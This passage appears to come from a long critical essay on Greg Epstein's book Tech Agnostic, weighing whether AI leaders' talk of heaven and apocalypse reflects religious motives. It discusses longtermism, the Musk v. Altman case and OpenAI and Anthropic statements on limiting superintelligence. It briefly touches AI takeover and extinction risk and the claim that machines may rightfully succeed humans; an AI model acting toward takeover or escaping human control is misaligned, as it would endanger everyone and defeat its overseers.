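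Effective altruists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover this century at around 3 percent in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), while Yudkowsky thinks that AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a center of longtermist research, argues in an interview on the podcast *Bio(un)ethical* that longtermists overestimate existential risk. None of these estimates comes from a long record of similar events, so a reader can reasonably distrust them all. But people can dispute the assumptions behind them and change their minds, which is harder with a revealed doctrine.

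Hell is also an odd match for extinction. A believer can escape hell by believing or behaving well, which is why preaching about it works. An AI catastrophe would be closer to Noah's flood without the ark, because it would kill effective altruists who gave away half their salaries along with the people who mocked them.

### Trillions of digital people

The heaven Epstein describes comes from "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe, including digital ones, so each year of delay means that some good lives never happen. Epstein takes this to imply that anyone who doesn't put billions into AI companies now may be "committing genocide" against the AI people of the future, and says that Andreessen makes the same case. Epstein told Publishers Weekly that,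 by Bostrom's argument, failing to create these beings is essentially murdering them.

Bostrom concluded nearly the opposite, that someone who accepts the reasoning should try to make technology safe rather than fast. The universe will remain usable for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of its potential, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable time is a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 percent of that time. Epstein told the Center for Humane Technology that in most cases he wants a willingness to go slower, and Bostrom's essay supports that position on AI.

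There are two good objections to the essay. Many people don't think that a person who never exists has lost anything. The projection also assumes that people, or their digital successors, will want to fill the available space, although birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. Epstein could make both objections without calling the idea a heaven.

Worrying about AI doesn't depend on this heaven either. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million deaths on average. That would justify a lot of effort even if nobody ever built a digital mind. Brennan makes the related point that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger within decades and think it fairly likely, so they aren't acting on a one in a billion chance of saving a distant paradise.

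### An apocalypse already here

Heaven and hell matter to Epstein mainly because he thinks they distract people from present suffering. His main example is the Detroit chapter. He told Hendrix that the city's camera network, the Green Light project, exists so that white suburbanites can feel safe when they come in for sports and shopping, while nobody repairs the conditions that lead to crime. Gilliard's remark that the apocalypse is already here but unevenly distributed adapts a line about the future usually credited to the novelist William Gibson. Gilliard is challenging people who fear a catastrophe but count only the kind that would reach them too.

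Epstein gives other examples of present harm. He told the Center for Humane Technology that data centers were using perhaps 20 percent of the water in one area near Mexico City, where farmers were running out. The law professor Danielle Citron told him that people who aim to build a society for future cyborgs seem to lack flesh-and-blood relationships. The water shortage is a much stronger argument than Citron's remark, which is a guess about strangers' private lives.

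Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders give to both present and future causes, and that some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics also donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Most of what helps people now, such as peace, health and education, also helps humanity later. Caring about future people can make a present problem more urgent. Most victims of climate change have not been born yet, and Brennan thinks a consistent longtermist might consider a temporary ban on airplanes. In Brennan's view, longtermists and their critics disagree on the factual question of whether AI is likely to cause a disaster soon.

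That is mostly right, but it doesn't fully answer Gilliard. A movement can fund malaria nets and still mostly ignore police cameras. But Epstein would need evidence that money or attention moved from surveillance to extinction risk to show that fear of extinction is the reason, and he doesn't offer any in his interviews. Most people who ignore surveillance in Detroit have never heard of longtermism, so the neglect can have other causes.

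### One faith or several?

Brennan's essay targets the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping outlooks popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, like Epstein, describes these outlooks together as a secular religion with a heaven that people build for themselves.

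Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Republicans and Democrats would look similar to a medieval peasant in the same way, because they agree on voting and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work in AI have never heard of any of these movements.

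The same complaint applies to Epstein when he says that Bostrom and Andreessen make the same case. Andreessen's manifesto names "existential risk" as one of the ideas used to demoralize society, so he regards the effective altruists' central concern as enemy propaganda. Epstein could reasonably answer that Catholics and Protestants fought each other while sharing a Bible. But then he can't say what the tech religion requires people to do about AI, because one sect wants to build it faster and another wants to stop building it.

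Brennan also replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, which is an awkward point for Epstein, a humanist chaplain. If a community that works together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion."

### Resemblance and truth

Daniel Barcay raised the most important objection when he interviewed Epstein. When Epstein called talk of transforming all human life "profoundly religious", Barcay answered that this "doesn't mean that they're wrong". He feared that godlike language would hide the responsibility of the people designing AI, and that this would matter most if the grand claims turned out to be right. A prediction can resemble a prophecy for many reasons, and whether it comes true depends on what the machines can do.

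Epstein partly accepts this. He remarked in the same interview that tech, unlike some religions, has a "non-zero chance of actually causing an apocalypse". If so, a warning about one should be judged on its evidence. He told Krohn that any view of what the world will look like in ten or twenty years is "a faith proposition", even when it rests on evidence. But by that standard, an actuary's long-term forecasts would also be matters of faith. A forecast differs from an article of faith in how much evidence supports it and whether the forecaster would give it up if the evidence changed.

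In 2024, Epstein granted that a chatbot that could pass for human was "pretty cool", but he did not see enough evidence that AI would transform everything, and he regarded most such talk as myth or religion. After he left the conversation, Barcay and his co-host Aza Raskin agreed that he had been a little too dismissive of what the technology could do. One of Epstein's favorite examples was Google's AI suggesting glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, but an argument based on one model's mistakes is outdated once the next model is released.

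His skepticism was also hard to reconcile with his own warnings. He had told the Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* (2024) that AI was promising or threatening to "supersede religion or outpace it", which would be a transformation. By December 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 70 million requests about religion every week, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026). People were asking chatbots to interpret scripture and bringing them prayers and confessions. Some of those requests are surely for homework, and someone who asks a chatbot about the Psalms may be using it to practice an existing religion. Still, the number supports Epstein's warning about religion much better than it supports his doubt that AI would change very much.

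A chatbot that hears confessions brings nobody closer to the promises that most resemble heaven, such as Kurzweil's end of death or Cannon's resurrection, and the trillions of digital people remain an idea in a philosophy paper. Epstein's agnosticism suits these promises well. The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 needs a different kind of scrutiny, because people can check progress toward it before then.

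## How much can the book show about AI leaders' motives?

Epstein makes claims about why people build AI as well as how they talk. He told the Center for Humane Technology that a religious set of ideas is "animating the investment of trillions of dollars", and he thinks a fear of worthlessness explains much of tech's theology. These are claims about motives, which may differ from the reasons people give in public.

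### Whom he interviewed

Epstein conducted nearly two hundred interviews. In the introduction he lists venture capitalists, chief executives, engineers, gig workers, labor activists, psychotherapists, clergy and historians, among others. That is a good range for a book about how technology affects people's lives, but it includes few leaders of the AI industry. The interviewees he names in the introduction are scholars such as Furman, Hicks, Sharf and Foerst. He quotes the most powerful figures from their published writing. His notes cite tweets by Musk, Dorsey and Altman, Andreessen's manifesto, and Zuckerberg's letter to his staff when Facebook went public.

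Epstein doesn't mention interviewing the head of any leading AI lab, either in the introduction or in his long conversations with Hendrix and the Center for Humane Technology. Levandowski never answered him. Kurzweil did, but he doesn't run Google's AI lab, and Epstein questioned him only just before the book came out.

Barbour has nearly the opposite complaint. He says much of the book consists of interviews with industry and academic elites, and he credits Epstein's "incredible access" to Harvard and MIT. About halfway through, Epstein asks how many traumatized content moderators in Manila and lithium miners in the Congo there are for every executive who benefits from AI. Later he calls for close-up studies of the people tech treats as extras. Barbour thinks Epstein should have asked himself those questions. Both complaints can be right, since the book may focus too much on professors and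 executives to show what the industry does to miners, and still include too few heads of labs to show why they build AI.

### "Magic intelligence in the sky"

One sentence in the introduction shows how Epstein uses quotations. He writes that tech leaders predict a future in which humanity communes with an "artificial superintelligence", or "magic intelligence in the sky", which they say will be an almost literal god. His note cites a 2019 LessWrong post by a user called Akka, titled "God Is an AGI We Make in the Future", and a November 2023 Financial Times interview with Altman.

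Altman was describing what OpenAI sells, a few days after the company announced custom versions of ChatGPT and a store for them. He said that people took the lab, ChatGPT, the store and the Microsoft partnership for OpenAI's products, but that these were only channels into "our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*, a report on the trade site The Decoder, added that such intelligence is expensive and that Altman was also hoping for more money from Microsoft.

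Altman didn't mention a god or communing with one, and "in the sky" was probably a joke about cloud computing. In the full interview, which a finance site reposted as Today in the Markets' *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'*, he also used the word "magic" about competition among chipmakers: "the magic of capitalism is doing its thing here." He also said his models couldn't yet produce new knowledge, as Newton did when he invented calculus. That was an ordinary technical assessment, and it soon went out of date. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

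So the reference to a god comes from Akka and the reference to magic from Altman, but Epstein attributes both to "tech leaders". He generalizes in the same way in the previous sentence, where he writes that AI engineers say they have created "sentient souls". His note cites an article about only one engineer, whom Google fired.

Barbour quotes lines that suit Epstein's purpose better. Altman has said that he prays to be on God's side, and that working on AI models "definitely feels like being on the side of the angels". The first adapts a saying usually attributed to Abraham Lincoln, and the second is a common idiom for being in the right. Altman evidently thinks his work is good, or wants others to think so, but many nurses would also say that their work is good.

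### From a quotation to a motive

To infer a motive from a phrase like Altman's, Epstein needs to show that Altman said it, meant it religiously and believes it, that the belief drives his decisions, and that other leaders share it. A published interview is enough to show that Altman said it. The book is mostly reliable about what leaders said, though it paraphrases some statements loosely, such as Dorsey's tweet.

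The best way to find out whether someone means a phrase religiously is to ask. Epstein asked Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, but does not report asking Altman.

It is harder to show that AI leaders believe what they say, because that requires evidence from settings where they have nothing to sell. The evidence is strongest for Kurzweil, who has organized his daily life around surviving until the singularity. For the heads of the labs, Epstein relies on public statements.

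To show that a belief drives someone's decisions, Epstein needs a case in which the belief and ordinary self-interest would lead to different choices. Altman's search for trillions of dollars for data centers isn't such a case, because an executive who thought AI was merely an excellent business would want that money too.

Finally, leaders disagree about religious language. In a clip that the Center for Humane Technology played before its interview, Zuckerberg complained that people in the industry talk "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.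 In an earlier essay, published the same month as *Tech Agnostic*, Amodei had complained that many leaders of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Both men support Epstein's view of their competitors but exempt themselves, which is in their interest.

Epstein counted how often Andreessen wrote "we believe", but he didn't count how often tech leaders talk this way or how many of them don't. Tech leaders give thousands of hours of interviews, so anyone who looks for religious phrases in them will find some. A fairer test would be to count the religious, commercial and scientific language in every interview that the heads of the largest labs gave in one year. The count would include both Musk's warning that AI developers are "summoning the demon" and the many remarks about chip supply.

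### A secondhand story and a distant diagnosis

Epstein's most startling story about motive is hearsay. Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired, told him that Kurzweil designed Gemini, Google's main AI model, to resurrect his own dead father. When Epstein told Hendrix about this, Epstein said Kurzweil was "perhaps" leading the work with that idea in mind. But he immediately concluded that if tech people want him to stop calling tech a religion, "they really need to stop acting so religiously."

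Part of the story is plausible, because Kurzweil has long talked about recreating his father from his father's writings. But that doesn't show that Google built Gemini for this purpose. Lemoine lost his job in July 2022, the year before Google announced Gemini, so he wasn't there to see why the company built it. Most of the hundreds of people who worked on the model presumably had no interest in Kurzweil's father. Epstein could have asked Kurzweil about the story when they spoke, but the only exchange he recounts in either interview is the one about whether life has been meaningful so far.

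His psychological explanation, that technologists are gifted children who never felt loved for themselves, has a similar problem when he applies it to particular people. He told Hendrix that Musk "doesn't really understand healthy human relationships", and that Musk turned to technology because his attempts to relate to people had so often failed. In *The Silicon Valley Religion* (Rushkoff, 2024), Epstein invites people to look at the "demigods" of tech for a while and ask, "do they seem fulfilled?"

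Nobody can tell what motivates an AI leader by watching him on a stage. In 1964 more than a thousand American psychiatrists told a magazine that Barry Goldwater was psychologically unfit to be president, and their profession was so embarrassed that it later told its members not to diagnose public figures they hadn't examined. Epstein is a chaplain, so the rule doesn't bind him, but the reason for it still applies. He has firsthand evidence about the students and others he has counseled, but people who seek out a chaplain are probably more troubled than people who don't.

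The explanation is also too flexible. Barcay recalled Miller's view that grandiosity and depression are two forms of the same condition, and suggested that tech's grand claims might come from a feeling of not being enough. Epstein agreed. On that view, a boastful founder and a gloomy one would both support the diagnosis, and it is hard to see what kind of founder would count against it.

### Believers or salesmen?

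Epstein offers two explanations for leaders' use of religious language. The first is that they believe it, because they fear death or worthlessness and have found a story that helps. The second is that they use it to get money. He told the Center for Humane Technology that people have long used religion to awe others and "get them to open their wallets". In *When technology becomes religion*, an interview with the Israeli technology site CTech, he likewise argued that tech companies sell themselves by promising salvation.

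The two accounts predict different conduct. A sincere believer in a coming paradise would talk about it in private as well as in public, and would keep building after investors lost interest. A salesman would talk about paradise mostly when he needed money, and would stop when it began to frighten customers. The timing of Altman's "magic intelligence" remark fits the salesman slightly better, although a sincere believer would also need to raise money.

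A leader can also be both a believer and a salesman. A preacher who grows rich from the prosperity gospel has a financial incentive to believe it. After Epstein left the conversation, Barcay said that some technologists are Machiavellian and make up stories because they sell, while others are genuinely trying to improve people's lives. That is probably right, but Epstein has no method for telling which leaders are which. The difference affects how to respond to them. Skeptical questions might change a believer's mind, but auditors would be more useful with a salesman, who already knows the answers.

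Epstein's best defense is that he is only offering a way of looking at the subject, as he told Hendrix's listeners, and that technologists themselves chose to talk about miracles and angels. This is a good defense of most of the book, because investors, employees and legislators act on public language whatever the speaker privately thinks. But it doesn't cover his claims about what drives trillions of dollars of investment or what is wrong with Musk, which are claims about causes and need evidence from closer to the decisions.

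### What the founders wrote in private

Some of that evidence became public when Musk sued OpenAI. He had given the organization $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission. The exhibits, which The Verge (2026) listed, include emails, text messages and entries from Brockman's diary. The founders wrote some of the messages years before they had a chatbot to sell, so those messages are better evidence of belief than an interview.

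The founders took AGI seriously in private. AI Directory reports that in 2017 Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, warned Musk that letting one person control OpenAI could lead to the kind of "AGI dictatorship" they feared from competitors. Musk was preoccupied with Google's lab, DeepMind. He compared it to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, and once asked over dinner whether DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, was evil. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that when the founders were choosing a name, he suggested "Freemind" as a contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" mindset, a phrase from Tolkien. In these exchanges the founders discuss who will hold an enormous power, but nobody proposes to worship it.

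The same emails complicate Epstein's claim that religious ideas drive the investment. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Microsoft nonetheless became OpenAI's largest investor. It was partly worried about losing out to Amazon's cloud business, and that worry apparently helped motivate the investment.

The testimony is less reliable than the emails because both sides wanted to win. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said OpenAI began, in effect, with an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. If Page meant it, he holds something close to the belief Epstein describes, that machines may rightfully succeed people. But the story comes from Musk, and it makes him humanity's defender. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI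 trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman, by contrast, testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children when he died.

The court never decided between them. In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) pointed out that the jury had sidestepped the case's central questions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had appeared after two weeks of testimony. Lawyers also choose exhibits to help their side, so even genuine emails give a partial picture.

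### What insiders saw

Reporters who talk to employees can learn how leaders behave when investors aren't present. For *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 250 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives, she said in an interview on Cockatoo, a transcription site. Epstein did fewer interviews and spread them across all of Tech.

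This kind of reporting has also produced the best support for Epstein's thesis. In 2023, three people who had worked with Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Atlantic that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. Gravestein, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the passage. The Atlantic article also described a ritual at a company retreat, where Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. The evidence for this ritual comes from witnesses rather than from a slogan.

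Even so, it doesn't show that faith drove Sutskever's decisions. Later that year he helped remove Altman as chief executive, which was probably his most consequential act at the company. The document he prepared for the board began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, a complaint that someone without that faith could also have made.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* about Hassabis and DeepMind, thinks that fear of AI helped create the labs. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. This supports the view that AI leaders sincerely fear the "hell" Epstein describes, because warning about AI was not a way to raise much money in 2010. But insiders have loyalties and grudges, and biographers tend to like the people who give them access. Mallaby told Ferriss (2026) that Hassabis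 had first struck him at conferences as a twinkly-eyed and approachable guy next door.

### The statements of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement on superintelligence, *People must remain in control of the future*. It opens with the words "Our core belief", which seems to fit Epstein's comparison of technology to religion. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up.

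If this promise is sincere, it fits poorly with the idea that the people making it hope to commune with a god. Epstein could answer that they now fear hell. But if building superintelligence and refusing to build it both count as religious, nothing the labs do can test whether their leaders' motives are religious.

This, too, is only a public statement, like the one about magic intelligence. It requires little of OpenAI until other labs agree to the limits, and in it Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed and sarcastically wished that someone could do something about the pace.

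The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. This is better evidence than a proposal, because a delay slows Anthropic whether or not its competitors join in. It comes closest to a choice that could show whether he acts from belief or self-interest. But Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but they are also the most valuable thing the company owns, so a chief executive who cared only about money would want to protect them too.
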